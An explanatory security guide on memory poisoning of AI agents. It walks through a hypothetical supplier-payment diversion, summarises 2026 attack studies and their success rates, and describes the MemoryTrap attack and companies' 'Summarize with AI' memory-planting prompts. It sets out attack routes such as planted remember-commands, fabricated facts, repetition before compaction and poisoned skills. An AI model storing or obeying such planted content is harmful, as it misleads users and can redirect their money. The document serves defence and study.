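# Security guidance on protecting the memory of AI agents from poisoning

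## How agent memory works and why an attack can outlast a session

An AI agent is a system in which a language model plans and takes actions through tools, which are software functions that let it read email, search files, edit code or send a payment. Many agents now keep notes from one conversation to the next, which saves users from repeating their preferences. If an attacker gets false or malicious content into the material an agent carries forward, it can affect what the agent does weeks later. Security researchers call this memory poisoning. Agencies and industry groups recommend several defences, such as recording where an entry came from or deleting entries after a set time. How well any of them works depends on who writes the notes and how the notes are fed back to the model.

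### Why a language model needs an external store

A language model can hold information in its parameters, the numbers set during training that don't change in ordinary use, or in its context window, the limited text it reads each time it produces an answer. Developers cannot update the parameters quickly, which is why an agent needs memory to adapt to what happens to it, according to the survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025).

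Within a single conversation, the model seems to remember earlier turns because the software around it puts them back in the context window with every new message. A session is one continuous run or conversation, and when it ends, the software clears the model's working context. Anthropic states in the documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, that each session begins with a fresh context window. VentureBeat quotes the company as saying that, in long projects, "each new session begins with no memory of what came before".

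A bigger context window improves recall within a session, as Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, but its contents don't automatically carry over to the next one. So developers add a store outside the model, often a folder of text files or a database, along with software that copies parts of it back into the model's input. Agent memory is the content an agent stores in one session and reads in later ones.

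Some systems keep memory inside the model. Hu and colleagues distinguish token-level memory, which consists of separate units that a person can open and edit, from parametric memory (held in the model's parameters) and latent memory (held in its internal states). Lin and colleagues describe a system, MemT-1.0, in which every update changes a matrix of numbers. To correct a false fact there, an auditor would first need evidence of which updates produced it. An entry that nobody can locate is hard to label or delete, so most of the controls that agencies recommend make sense only for token-level memory, which is also the most common form.

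### What survives a session

Persistent context is the broader term. It covers everything that survives a session and can re-enter the model's input, whether or not the agent wrote it.

Extracted facts, the simplest kind of memory, are short statements that a model pulls out of a conversation, such as a user's preferred airline. Records of past tasks describe what the agent did and how it turned out, so that the agent can repeat what worked. In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) separate these records from procedural memory, which holds reusable sets of steps, often called skills. They consider procedures the more damaging target, because an agent carries them out, whereas it only consults facts.

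To save space, many agents keep only a summary of a conversation when it ends or nears the limit of the context window. Developers call this step compaction. The agent loses any details the summary omits, and those it keeps may appear without their original context, including any sign of who said them.

People usually write instruction files. In Claude Code, a developer puts build commands and project conventions in a file named CLAUDE.md, and the agent also keeps its own notes based on the user's corrections and preferences. Claude Code loads both at the start of every conversation. Anthropic's documentation describes both as context, not enforced configuration, and directs developers who must block an action to a separate mechanism that works regardless of what the model decides. The model therefore receives the developer's rules and its own notes in much the same way, as text it will probably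 follow.

Indexed documents reach the model through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which fetches stored documents that match a request and adds them to the model's input. Hu and colleagues note that RAG historically drew on static collections, while agent memory comes from the agent's own activity, though they concede that newer systems blur this distinction. The security difference is mostly who writes the stored content. An attacker who can edit a document in a company's shared index can poison it without the agent's help.

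### Write, store, retrieve, act

In a hypothetical attack, an AI accounts assistant with access to a company's documents and payment system reads a document from a supplier in March. An attacker has replaced the supplier's bank account number in the document with their own, and the assistant stores that number in its memory as the supplier's. In April, its user asks it to pay the supplier, and it sends the money to the attacker.

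*MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a set of synthetic test cases for attacks of this kind, includes a close parallel. An expense record lists Northstar Travel as the recipient of a reimbursement, but an imported note contains an instruction to use Harbor Clearing in future expense summaries. The agent saves this instruction as a default rule, and the note then disappears from its files. When the user requests a routine summary in a new session, the agent produces a complete one with Harbor Clearing as the recipient.

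**Write.** Something has to make the agent save the entry, and Dash and colleagues identify four routes. The supplier's document might contain an explicit command to remember the new account. The system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions to the model, might tell the agent to save relevant information, and a supplier's account number would qualify without any command in the document. Compaction might carry the number into a summary. Finally, the agent might turn the finished job into a skill for processing this supplier's invoices, with the number in one of the steps. Only the explicit command sets the entry's wording. On the other routes the model selects what to keep, so the attacker has to make the number look worth keeping. Repeating it helps during compaction, for instance, because the summarising model treats repetition as a sign of importance.

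**Store.** Memory software indexes entries between sessions, merges them with others, compresses them and discards some. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes a scheduled process called dreaming that reviews past sessions and memory stores and curates the memories, either automatically or after a person has looked at the changes. Lin and colleagues warn that a summariser with full authority to edit the store can turn a tentative claim into an apparent fact. They cite an experiment in which stored notes sometimes stated a claim more firmly than the user had. An entry that read "the supplier's latest document gives this account" could later read "the supplier's account is this".

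**Retrieve.** Stored text has no effect until software puts it into the model's input. *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes persistent content that the system loads by default from content that it loads only on some condition, such as a matching search or the opening of a file. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for memory poisoning, covers five open-source memory systems. One of them, Letta, always supplies a block of core memory. Another, Graphiti, keeps whole sessions but returns only the relations it has extracted from them, so a poisoned passage can stay in its store without ever being returned. The accounts example is easy for the attacker because a request to pay the supplier contains the supplier's name, and a search on that name is very likely to find the entry.

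**Act.** The model reads the retrieved text alongside the user's request and decides what to do. It may ignore the entry, and Yang and colleagues found that retrieval often led to no harmful action. Wang and colleagues therefore count whether an agent retains a bad rule separately from whether it adopts the rule in a later decision. But the April request leaves out the account number, the kind of detail the memory is meant to supply, so the false entry contradicts nothing the user has typed.

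Other researchers divide the process differently. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) uses a loop of writing, managing and reading, and Lin and colleagues add two phases, one for sharing memory between agents and one for forgetting and rollback. Both schemes are compatible with the four stages here.

### The same cycle in notation

Yang and colleagues reduce the cycle to two expressions. The first describes writing:

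M_t = U(M_{t-1}, τ_t)

M_t is the state of the memory after session t, and the memory starts empty. The symbol τ_t stands for the record of session t: the user's request, the agent's actions, whatever the tools returned, and the final response. U is the update, which covers everything the memory software does to fold that record into what it already held. The second expression describes reading:

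c_t = ρ(M_{t-1}, x_t)

Here x_t is the user's request in session t, ρ is the retrieval method, and c_t is the text it returns. The software joins c_t to the request before the model starts to reason.

Suppose the March session is number 10 and the April session is number 14. A tool returned the supplier's document, so the document is part of τ_10, and the update can carry the false account into M_10. U runs again in each of sessions 11 to 13 and may drop the entry, reword it or leave it unchanged. In April the software computes c_14 = ρ(M_13, x_14). If the entry is still in M_13 and the search finds it, the model receives the false account even though the document does not appear in session 14, so a filter that inspects only April's incoming documents would miss it.

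The notation also shows that U receives the whole record, τ_10, which contains both the user's words and the supplier's document. Some implementations might track which text came from which source, but the general form does not require it.

The April payment becomes part of τ_14, and U may write it into memory as a job successfully done. M_14 would then hold both the original false entry and a payment record that seems to confirm it, and deleting the March entry would leave the April one in place. Yang and colleagues call it persistence when the originally poisoned entry comes back, and propagation when a later write creates or alters another entry that carries the poison. Their benchmark excludes retrieved text from each new write so that old memories aren't copied into new ones, but the write still includes the agent's own actions.

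The attacker has to do very little. In the benchmark, the attacker adds text to the result of a single tool call and changes neither the user's requests nor the memory software. The two expressions simplify this by placing every read at the start of a session and every write at its end, while many real agents read and write partway through.

### How memory poisoning differs from neighbouring attacks

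Prompt injection is text that a model reads as data but follows as an instruction. It can come directly from whoever is typing, or indirectly from a web page or document the agent opens. It usually lasts only as long as the session. Once the software clears the context, the attacker has to get the text in front of the model again, whereas memory poisoning, as Dash and colleagues stress, needs only one successful write. Xie and colleagues compare this lasting form of injection with stored cross-site scripting, in which an attacker stores a malicious script in a website's data and the script runs later, when the site serves that data to a visitor.

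The two categories overlap but are not the same. An injected command is one way to poison a memory, but the document in the accounts example could do so with only a false account number. Dash and colleagues treat fabricated facts of this sort as a separate class of attack, one that contains no suspicious phrasing for a detector to find. Wang and colleagues argue that a source entitled to supply information is not necessarily entitled to set rules for the agent. That principle rules out the Harbor Clearing note, which tried to set a rule, but not the document in the accounts example, because a supplier is a natural source for its own bank details.

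An attacker who poisons training data plants material in the text a developer uses to train a model. This alters the model's parameters and can affect everyone who uses that model. Memory poisoning leaves the parameters unchanged and affects whoever relies on the poisoned memory store. In principle, someone can repair the damage by finding and removing the bad entry and anything the agent has derived from it.

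Direct tampering with a database requires access that the attacker in the accounts example never had. According to Xie and colleagues, AgentPoison, an attack from 2024, assumes this kind of privileged write access, whereas their own attacker can work only through the system's ordinary interfaces. Data integrity means assurance that data are accurate and that nobody has changed them without authority. Older models of data integrity deal at length with familiar problems such as stolen passwords and unauthorised edits. In March, however, the assistant was fully authorised to write to its own memory, and the entry was still wrong.

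### Measuring attacks, and the question for every control

Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of trials in which the attacker's intended effect occurs, but they define that effect differently. Dash and colleagues count an attack as successful if the store afterward contains the attacker's content or a paraphrase of it. Wang and colleagues require the agent to adopt the attacker's choice in a later session, and they calculate the rate only over cases where the agent had already retained the rule. Yang and colleagues use the term only for the session in which the poison arrives, and they give the measure for later sessions a different name. The accounts attack succeeds in March under the first definition but only in April under the second. Percentages from different papers therefore can't be compared without checking what each one counts.

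The terms for these controls have fairly settled meanings. A provenance tag is metadata that records where an entry came from and how far to trust that source. Isolation prevents one user, session or agent from reading or writing another's memory. Expiry, also called time to live, removes an entry automatically after a set time. Write screening automatically checks content before the agent stores it.

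The test for each of these controls is whether it still works when the agent itself wrote the bad entry, with valid credentials, during its rightful user's normal session. A control might keep strangers out of the database and keep customers' notes separate, but the accounts assistant would still pay the wrong account in April.

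## What attacks across sessions have achieved

Researchers have run attacks like the one on the accounts assistant thousands of times in the laboratory. They often manage to store false content, but getting the agent to act on it in a later session is harder and depends heavily on how the memory software selects what to show the model.

AgentPoison, which Chen, Xiang and colleagues published in 2024, requires direct write access to the agent's memory store. MINJA, from 2025, needs only ordinary queries to the agent, according to TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts*. Three studies from 2026 assume an attacker with even less access, who never talks to the agent and controls only something it reads.

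### False memories planted through a document

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an outsider could make an assistant store a made-up fact about its user. The attacker controls part of a document, web page or email that the user asks the assistant about, but can't see the memory store or the system prompt and takes no part in the later conversation. For instance, a hostile marketing page might make the assistant record that the user prefers a certain brand or always wants exported files sent to a particular address.

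The researchers built 700 test cases, each combining a realistic document, such as a news article or a court filing, with a false memory to plant. In 500 cases the memory was about the user's preferences, beliefs or personality, and in the other 200 it was about actions the agent should take. They ran the cases on six models that were current in the spring of 2026. They tested two setups, one in which the model itself decided what to save, as ChatGPT does, and one in which a separate memory manager read the conversation and decided.

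When models wrote their own memories, Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored the false preference in 64.2% of trials and GPT-5.5 in 99.8%, with the other four models in between. False instructions about actions were harder to plant, with Sonnet 4.6 storing 6.5% of them and the others between 67% and 97%. A separate manager lowered nearly all of these rates, because the false claim then had to get past two models.

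These figures are for a carefully prepared attack. The researchers used one language model to propose wordings and another to criticise those that failed, then kept the wording that worked best on models not used in the search. The new attack planted a preference on GPT-5.4 in 99.4% of trials, compared with only 3.0% for an older, simpler attack that hid the false claim in a fake user review. A model's resistance to a known attack is therefore a poor guide to its resistance to a determined attacker.

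The researchers measured the later stages separately. They put 400 of the false memories into a store alongside harmless ones and opened new conversations without the original document. Half of the new requests were related to the false memory's subject. When another model chose which memories were relevant, it returned the false one for 90% to 98% of the related requests and 3% to 18% of the unrelated ones. Once retrieved, the false memory influenced 42% to 85% of related conversations, depending on the model, and 60% to 89% of related agent tasks, which ran in a simulated environment.

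Sonnet 4.6's figure for agent tasks was the lowest, but still 60%. It resisted the attack almost entirely at the storage step, so this resistance would offer much less protection if the false entry reached the store some other way.

With all three stages combined, the attack succeeded on related requests in 41.0% to 73.9% of cases for preferences and 3.0% to 66.0% for actions. Its success rate on unrelated requests never exceeded 5%. That low rate depends on having a model select the memories. When the researchers instead used a search by similarity of meaning, which always returns a fixed number of entries however weak the match, it retrieved the false action memories for at least 98% of unrelated agent tasks. Some assistants skip selection and give the model every stored memory.

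Pulipaka and colleagues also tried some of the attacks by hand on public web interfaces. ChatGPT and Claude each stored the false memory in 24 of 25 cases, and Kimi, a Chinese assistant, in 22 of 25. The researchers picked these cases from attacks that had already succeeded, so the results don't estimate how often a new attack would work. They do confirm that real products will store such memories. The tests covered only storage, and the researchers tested Gemini only in their own setup.

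Users often would not find out about a failed attempt. In trials where the model did not save the planted false preference, Claude openly refused the request 42% of the time, compared with 3% for GPT-5.4, which mostly answered the user's question and ignored the planted request. The software around the model also affected how many false memories it stored. GPT-5.5 stored far fewer when the researchers arranged its documents and memory tools the way Claude or Gemini does.

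Adding defensive instructions to the system prompt worked well on some models. One automatically refined set cut the storage of false preferences to zero on Claude and Gemini, and from 95.0% to 6.2% on Kimi. When the attacker could adapt to the new instructions, Kimi's rate rose to 64.6%, while the other two stayed at zero. Marking the document as untrusted kept Kimi below 5% even against the adapted attack, but left DeepSeek V4 Pro at 67% or more. A developer would have to test each defence on the model in use, and again after changing models.

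### Attacks that contain no command

The attack in *Hidden in Memory* still relies on an instruction to save something, which software can look for. The best document scanner that Pulipaka and colleagues tried got a near-perfect score for locating the planted text. The supplier's document in the accounts example, however, contains no instruction to save anything.

Dash and colleagues tested attacks with and without explicit commands. They sorted the attacks into six classes and built 3,240 test cases. In each case, the attacker plants material in a file, email, web page or tool result but cannot touch the memory store, the system prompt or the user's messages. They ran the cases on two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, both running GPT-OSS-120B. In the table, the rates for later sessions count only cases in which the agent had stored the false content.

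| Attack class | Why the agent saves the content | Stored, OpenClaw | Stored, HERMES | Affected a later session, OpenClaw | Affected a later session, HERMES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | The text tells it to remember something | 18% | 43% | 44% | 86% |
| Conditional command | The text tells it to save something once the user gives a likely reply, such as "yes" | 68% | 76% | 14% | 93% |
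| Repetition before compaction | A repeated claim looks important enough to keep in a summary | 45% | 85% | 11% | 70% |
| Fabricated fact | A false statement looks like useful information | 8% | 65% | 6% | 42% |
| False precedent | An invented record looks like a past success | 32% | 73% | 12% | 35% |
| Poisoned skill | A finished job containing a harmful step looks reusable | – | 58% | – | 62% |

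OpenClaw doesn't turn finished jobs into skills, so the last class doesn't apply to it.

Multiplying the two rates within each class and averaging the results gives a success rate across both stages of about 43% on HERMES and 5% on OpenClaw. Both agents used the same model, so the gap comes from their design. HERMES saves information more readily, compacts its memory after only 2,200 characters, and puts its stored memory into the system prompt at the start of every session. OpenClaw reads its memory only when the model calls a search tool. Dash and colleagues point out that the features that make HERMES easier to poison are meant to help it with long tasks.

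If the accounts attack behaved like the other fabricated facts, it would succeed at both stages in about 27% of attempts on HERMES and about 0.5% on OpenClaw. Those rates come from one model, and a different one might save more or less to memory. For email, Slack and web tasks, the benchmark also labelled the poisoned text and told the agent to treat it as untrusted. A live agent might get no such warning, so the real rates for those tasks could be higher.

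Dash and colleagues trace the attacks to nine weaknesses. One is that once the model decides to save something, the entry is typically stored without a check. HERMES also revises its skills after use and treats any step that ran without error as sound, so a harmful step can become more firmly established each time the agent carries it out.

They then tried four existing defences against prompt injection. PromptArmor, which uses a large language model as a guard, gave the best balance. It flagged 68% of the poisoned inputs and 1% of the harmless ones. It caught 84% of the attacks with telltale signs, such as commands or repetition, but only 43% of those without. The weakest, DataFilter, caught 23% of the poisoned inputs and wrongly flagged more than half of the harmless ones.

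Dash and colleagues conclude that the weakness is structural, but their retraining results support a slightly milder conclusion. After training on examples of memory poisoning, the detector PIGuard caught 47% of the attacks without telltale signs, up from 18%, but its false-alarm rate rose from 0.3% to 5.3%.

### Following one entry through many sessions

Poison can stay in an agent's memory indefinitely, so testing its effect in only one later session is limited. In Yang and colleagues' MemoryDojo benchmark, the agent encounters the poison in the first session, then continues through a series of ordinary office, travel, banking or messaging tasks, each in a new session. The main experiment used GPT-5.6 Luna and had 93 such runs of 3 to 35 sessions.

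They tried a plain version of the attack and an optimised one, and the table gives the results for the optimised one. In that version, another model received a description of the memory system and refined the attack text on practice tasks, so the attacker knows more about the target than in the other two studies. The table's last column comes from a harder test with 31 longer runs, each repeated for four attacker goals. The tasks in these runs mixed all four areas, and the memory already held about 50 sessions of harmless conversation.

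| Memory system | Runs where it stored the poison | Later tasks where it returned the poison | Later tasks where the attacker's goal occurred | Runs where the goal occurred at least once | The same, with a long harmless history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98% | 93% | 44% | 71% | 31% |
| Graphiti | 100% | 31% | 9% | 30% | 13% |
| Letta | 96% | 72% | 46% | 51% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 77% | 72% | 21% | 40% | 22% |
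| Memora | 99% | 93% | 30% | 67% | 45% |

Graphiti stored the poison every time, but its searches seldom returned it, so the poison affected later tasks less than it did in the other systems. An audit that only checked the store for bad entries would rate Graphiti as badly as A-MEM. Mem0 was the only system that often failed to store the poison, possibly because it uses a model to extract facts from each session and discards the rest.

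Optimisation also made the attack less likely to work immediately and more likely to affect later tasks. On A-MEM, the share of runs in which the agent obeyed the planted text straight away fell from 25% to 19%, while the share of later tasks affected rose from 21% to 44%. Graphiti and Mem0 showed the same pattern. A tester who watched only the first session would have thought the attack was getting weaker. Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can “Poison” Their Memories* reports that University of Calgary researchers found similar delays in 2,614 simulated runs.

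The poison also spread within the store. In the optimised attack on A-MEM, 63% of later retrievals containing poison included an entry that a subsequent write had created or altered. Yang and colleagues suggest that several matching entries may make the attacker's instruction look like an established requirement.

A long harmless history weakened the attack on every system, even compared with runs that mixed the same tasks but started with an empty memory. Letta, otherwise the most affected system, showed no effect. Pulipaka and colleagues had found that existing memories usually made little difference to whether a model stored a false one, and MemoryDojo's storage rates did not fall much either. The old entries helped mainly by competing with the poison at retrieval. Someone who has used an assistant for a year may therefore be harder to attack than a benchmark agent with an empty store.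 The attacker's goal still occurred at least once in 45% of the runs on Memora, although it affected only about 5% of the later tasks.

### MemoryTrap

In those three studies, the agent or its memory software writes the false entry. Cisco researchers found and named MemoryTrap, a more direct route into Claude Code.

The attack starts when a developer asks Claude Code to set up a repository (a folder of project code) from an untrusted source. Claude Code sees that the project depends on other software packages and offers to install them with npm, a widely used package manager, and the developer approves. npm lets a package run its own code during installation, which attackers already exploit in other ways. In this attack, that code overwrote Claude Code's memory files for every project on the machine. It also changed a global setting so that a script ran before each of the developer's requests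 and added its output to the model's context. Another change turned automatic memory back on at the next launch if the developer had turned it off.

The version of Claude Code that Cisco tested loaded the first 200 lines of a memory file into the system prompt, where the model treated them as trusted instructions. The researchers first planted a harmless instruction to begin every response with a certain phrase, and Claude Code followed it each time. They then planted bad security advice and asked where to store an API key, a secret code that gives a program access to a service. Claude Code recommended putting the key in a source file that the developer would share with the rest of the project, and gave no warning.

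Anthropic responded in version 2.1.50 by removing user memories from the system prompt, so stored text no longer has the same authority over the model. A script running under the developer's account can still edit the memory files. Anthropic told Cisco that this is intentional because it treats the machine's user as fully trusted, and that users are responsible for vetting the packages they install. In *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, a post published by OWASP, an industry group that writes security guidance, one of the researchers calls the change the right fix for the attack path they found. The researcher also asks how many other tools still trust their stored context in this way.

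MemoryTrap is more like ordinary malware than the accounts attack is. Its hostile code edited Claude Code's memory files directly, so a rule that only Claude Code may change them could have stopped the attack.

The case is also a demonstration by researchers, and Cisco reported no victims. Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026) introduces it as showing that one poisoned memory can spread between users and subagents. But Cisco demonstrated persistence across one developer's projects and sessions, and mentioned the spread of bad practices to teammates only as a possibility.

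### Use outside the laboratory

The best evidence of real use comes from advertising. *Manipulating AI memory for profit* (Microsoft, 2026) describes websites with "Summarize with AI" buttons that open the visitor's AI assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains a request to summarize the page and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future.

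Microsoft's researchers spent 60 days reviewing links to AI assistants that appeared in email traffic, and found 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies. News coverage often repeats these figures, which match the original report, though the report's opening summary gives the number of prompts as "over 50".

The number is a count of different prompts, so we can't tell from it how many people clicked, how many assistants stored the instruction, or whether any recommendation changed. It may also be too low, because the researchers counted only links they found in email.

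All the companies were real businesses, including a security vendor, and Microsoft found no hackers or scammers among them. Many could have used a free ready-made tool such as CiteMET, which its promoters offer as a way to "build presence in AI memory". De Wet (2026) reports in *Microsoft found an LLM attack in the wild* that the prompt engineer behind CiteMET says the word "remember" was never intended to be coercive.

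It is less clear how well the prompts worked. Microsoft says their effect varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. Its examples of serious harm are hypothetical. They include a finance chief who commits millions to the wrong cloud provider and a business owner who loses the company's reserves on cryptocurrency.

In all three laboratory studies, the attacker's text arrives in a document or a tool result, and the user's messages are genuine. A "Summarize with AI" button instead puts a company's text into the user's message. A defence that trusts the user but not documents would treat the company's instruction as the user's. Low attack success rates in those studies therefore wouldn't show that an assistant can resist this technique, the only one companies are known to have used.

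There is much less evidence of criminal use. Dash and colleagues refer to real-world incidents involving Gemini, Microsoft Azure and Amazon Bedrock, but they cite only Microsoft's report and two publications by security researchers. Yang and colleagues cite a report by the security firm Socket on the TrapDoor campaign as recent threat intelligence on the risk. TrapDoor spread cryptocurrency-stealing software through 34 packages in May 2026. Neither paper traces a financial loss to a poisoned memory.

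Practitioners describe a similar situation. In November 2026, *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, 2026) quoted David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the IT company Conscia, among others. He thought that attackers were not yet using the technique broadly, that most demonstrations had come from researchers, and that organisations had some time to prepare.

He may be right, but memory poisoning would be easy to miss. Microsoft notes that users may not realise anyone has tampered with their assistant. Its researchers could find the promotional prompts by searching links for words such as "remember" and "trusted", but that kind of search would miss a false account number.

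## What the guidance documents say about memory

The industry group OWASP has published the most complete list of controls for protecting agent memory. Six government agencies have issued a joint guide to AI agents, but it has only a few sentences on memory. Microsoft and the cloud provider Amazon Web Services (AWS) describe controls for their own products. All of this advice is voluntary.

### The six agencies' guide

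The Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the US National Security Agency and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies released it in May 2026 for governments, operators of critical infrastructure and companies that design, build or run agents. They present their advice as recommended practices. In a disclaimer, they describe it as general and accept no liability for losses from relying on it.

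The agencies' guide groups the risks of AI agents under five headings: privileges, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability. Memory has no heading of its own, and the term "memory poisoning" does not appear. The agencies do warn about data poisoning, but they define it as the corruption of training data, which is a different attack.

The word "memory" occurs five times in the guide's main text. One use refers to a computer's working memory, which an attacker might use up by overloading the system, and another appears in a list of an agent's parts. The agencies also warn that memory, like tools and outside data sources, gives attackers another way in. In a design section called "Controlled context", they explain that software inserts data from memory into the model's context window, which greatly enlarges the attack surface. They add that agents "should consider the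 trust level of data sources when making decisions". They also list "memory interactions" among the things operators should monitor for anomalies, along with user prompts, tool calls and the agent's internal reasoning.

That list gives no example of a suspicious memory interaction. The agencies also acknowledge that agent logs are often huge and repetitive, which makes it hard to find anything meaningful in them. When the accounts assistant saved the false bank details in March, the log entry would have looked like any other note about a supplier.

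#### The two practices for controlling context

Under "Controlled context", the agencies recommend a clear instruction hierarchy, an order of priority for the text a model reads. It might rank the developer's rules above anything in a web page. It could help against the Harbor Clearing note, as long as the memory software still marked the saved rule as coming from a note. It would not help with the supplier's account number, because the number doesn't conflict with any instruction.

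They also recommend grounding the model, which here means using RAG to give it relevant material to work from. This is meant to reduce hallucinations, the plausible but false statements a model produces when it lacks the facts. Grounding protects against the model's own mistakes, but it relies on the retrieved material being sound. In April, the accounts assistant is well grounded, but it gets the wrong account number because the records it retrieves are wrong.

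The advice to consider how much to trust a source is more relevant, but it is hard to follow once a session has ended. In April, the accounts assistant can consider where the number came from only if the software saved the source too. The agencies don't recommend saving the source with the entry, but they do recommend that agents show where key parts of a response came from and that logs record which tools the agent used and what it retrieved. An investigator could use those records to trace the payment back to the document, but the model doesn't read the logs when it decides whether to pay.

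#### Controls that a developer could extend to memory

Several of the agencies' general recommendations could apply to memory. The agencies recommend that developers validate and sanitise all agent inputs and filter them for prompt injection. They also recommend security controls wherever information enters or leaves the system, such as at user inputs, tool calls, data pre-processing and model inference. Their examples don't include saving an entry to memory, though a careful developer might add controls there too.

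The agencies recommend placing high-risk agents in separate domains so that one failure does less damage. They come closest to discussing how to separate users' data in an example of excessive permissions, where a calendar bot can read everyone's meetings instead of only the requester's. The same reasoning would apply to a shared memory store, but the agencies don't make that connection.

They also recommend versioning and rollback, so that operators can return a system to "known-good agent behaviours". If the agent has memory, operators would need to restore the memory store as well, because going back to an earlier version of the software and its settings would leave the false account number in place.

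The agencies also recommend time limits in the guide, but only for access, not for anything an agent remembers. They say credentials should expire when a job is finished, and an agent that delegates a task should set a time limit on the delegation.

The agencies also say that agents should have no write access to audit logs and that a person should approve any request to delete the logs. They recommend cryptographic checks to detect changes to an agent's task definitions and constraints. They don't recommend any of these protections for the memory store, although its contents can change an agent's behaviour as much as a task definition can.

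The full text has no rules on tagging memories with their source, separating them by user or making them expire. It mentions memory in the introductory material and in the parts on designing and operating agents, but not in the parts on development and deployment, which contain the advice on input validation and isolation. A company could complete the whole deployment checklist without deciding whether its agent should have a memory.

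#### What the guide would do for the accounts assistant

The agencies' most effective advice against the accounts attack is that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, though this advice isn't about memory. Paying suppliers is neither low-risk nor non-sensitive, so a company that followed the advice would not have given the assistant access to its payment system.

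For companies that go ahead anyway, the agencies recommend checking critical parts of an agent's output against multiple sources. Comparing the account number with bank details the company already held would expose the fraud, no matter how the number got into memory. The second source has to be independent. The agencies also suggest having redundant agents check each other's outputs, but two agents that read the same poisoned store would agree on the wrong account.

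The guidance also calls for a person to approve high-impact actions in advance. This protects less well if the approver relies on what the assistant reports. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a set of slides by a co-lead of OWASP's work on agents, describes an assistant that tells a finance worker a supplier payment is safe because it has verified the policy requirements. A poisoned memory entry has influenced the verification, and the worker approves a fraudulent payment.

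The guide describes a hypothetical payment fraud in which an attacker compromises a minor tool connected to a procurement agent, then uses the agent's excessive permissions to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent carried out every step. The agencies blame broad permissions, implicit trust between agents and weak identity controls. Narrower permissions would limit the damage in that case. But the accounts assistant's job requires permission to pay suppliers, and the attacker only has to change where the money goes.

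The agencies discuss memory only briefly, which fits their view that organisations should manage AI agents within their existing security frameworks. The brevity also reflects their choice to refer readers elsewhere for threat analysis, to OWASP and to MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Their further reading includes OWASP's list of risks for agents and baseline AI security requirements from ETSI, a European standards body. They caution that some existing frameworks, including ATLAS, focus on language models and may miss attacks that are unique to agents.

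### OWASP's nine mitigations

OWASP (2025) published its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026* in December, five months before the agencies' guide. It covers ten security risks, with advice for people who build agents, defend them or decide how to use them. More than 100 experts, researchers and practitioners contributed, and OWASP says it took more than a year of research and review. OWASP cannot enforce it, but six government agencies refer to it, which gives it some extra standing.

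Many of the organisations that publish guidance on agents also contributed to this list. Sotiropoulos names the US standards agency NIST, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, Microsoft and AWS among those consulted, and staff from NIST, Microsoft and AWS sat on the expert review board. NIST hosts the slides, but they present OWASP's work, not NIST policy. When Microsoft or AWS recommends the same control as OWASP, their agreement is weaker evidence than if each had reached its view independently.

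The sixth risk, ASI06, is Memory and Context Poisoning. An earlier OWASP catalogue of threats to agents listed memory poisoning as T1. OWASP maintains a separate Top 10 for applications that use language models. The 2025 edition covers related problems, such as prompt injection, training data poisoning and weaknesses in the indexes that RAG systems search, but memory does not appear in any of its ten headings. OWASP issued a 2026 edition in the middle of this year.

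Sotiropoulos argues that memory is a risk of its own because developers increasingly adapt agents by letting them accumulate memories instead of retraining the model. Retraining is a controlled process that developers can inspect, but memories accumulate while the agent is in use, so risks that once arose in training now arise in the running system. The co-lead for ASI06, writing for OWASP about the MemoryTrap attack, argues that stored context deserves the same scrutiny as credentials because an agent may keep treating an attacker's text as legitimate guidance.

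The software developer Will Velida, in *Preventing Memory and Context Poisoning in AI Agents*, quotes the nine mitigations that OWASP lists under ASI06 and applies them to Biotrackr, a health-tracking assistant built as a side project. In summary, OWASP recommends:

1. Baseline data protection: encrypt data in storage and in transit, and grant only the access that each part of the system needs.
2. Content validation: scan every new memory write and model output for malicious or sensitive content before saving it, using both fixed rules and AI.
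3. Memory segmentation: keep user sessions and subject areas apart so that knowledge and sensitive data don't leak between them.
4. Access and retention: accept only authenticated, curated sources, limit access according to the task, and keep data for as short a time as its sensitivity requires.
5. Provenance and anomalies: require a source for what is stored, and look for suspicious updates or an unusual number of them.
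6. No automatic re-ingestion: prevent an agent's own outputs from returning to trusted memory automatically, where they could reinforce an error.
7. Resilience and verification: run adversarial tests, keep snapshots and versions that allow rollback, and have a person review high-risk actions. In shared stores, give each customer a separate namespace, score entries for trust, let unverified ones decay or expire, and be ready to quarantine suspected poison.
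8. Expiry: remove unverified memory after a time, to limit how long poison can last.
9. Retrieval weighted by trust and tenancy: require two factors, such as a provenance score and a human-verified tag, before using high-impact memory, and let low-trust entries decay.

The nine items overlap a good deal. The fourth, seventh, eighth and ninth all include some form of expiry or decay, and the seventh alone contains at least six separate measures. If an organisation reports adopting seven of the nine, it is therefore unclear which measures it has in place.

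#### How the nine apply to the accounts attack

Encryption, access limits and separate memories for each user would not have prevented the poisoned entry, because the accounts assistant wrote it while working for its rightful user. The supplier's document contained no command for a content scan to flag, and even the best-balanced filter in the tests by Dash and colleagues missed most attacks of this kind.

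The most promising item is OWASP's requirement of two factors before the assistant uses a high-impact memory. If payment details counted as high-impact, the assistant couldn't use the new account number until someone had verified it. But OWASP leaves the developer to decide which memories are high-impact and what counts as verification. A developer could count a user clicking "approve" on a list of 40 new memories as verification of the account number, even if the user hadn't checked it.

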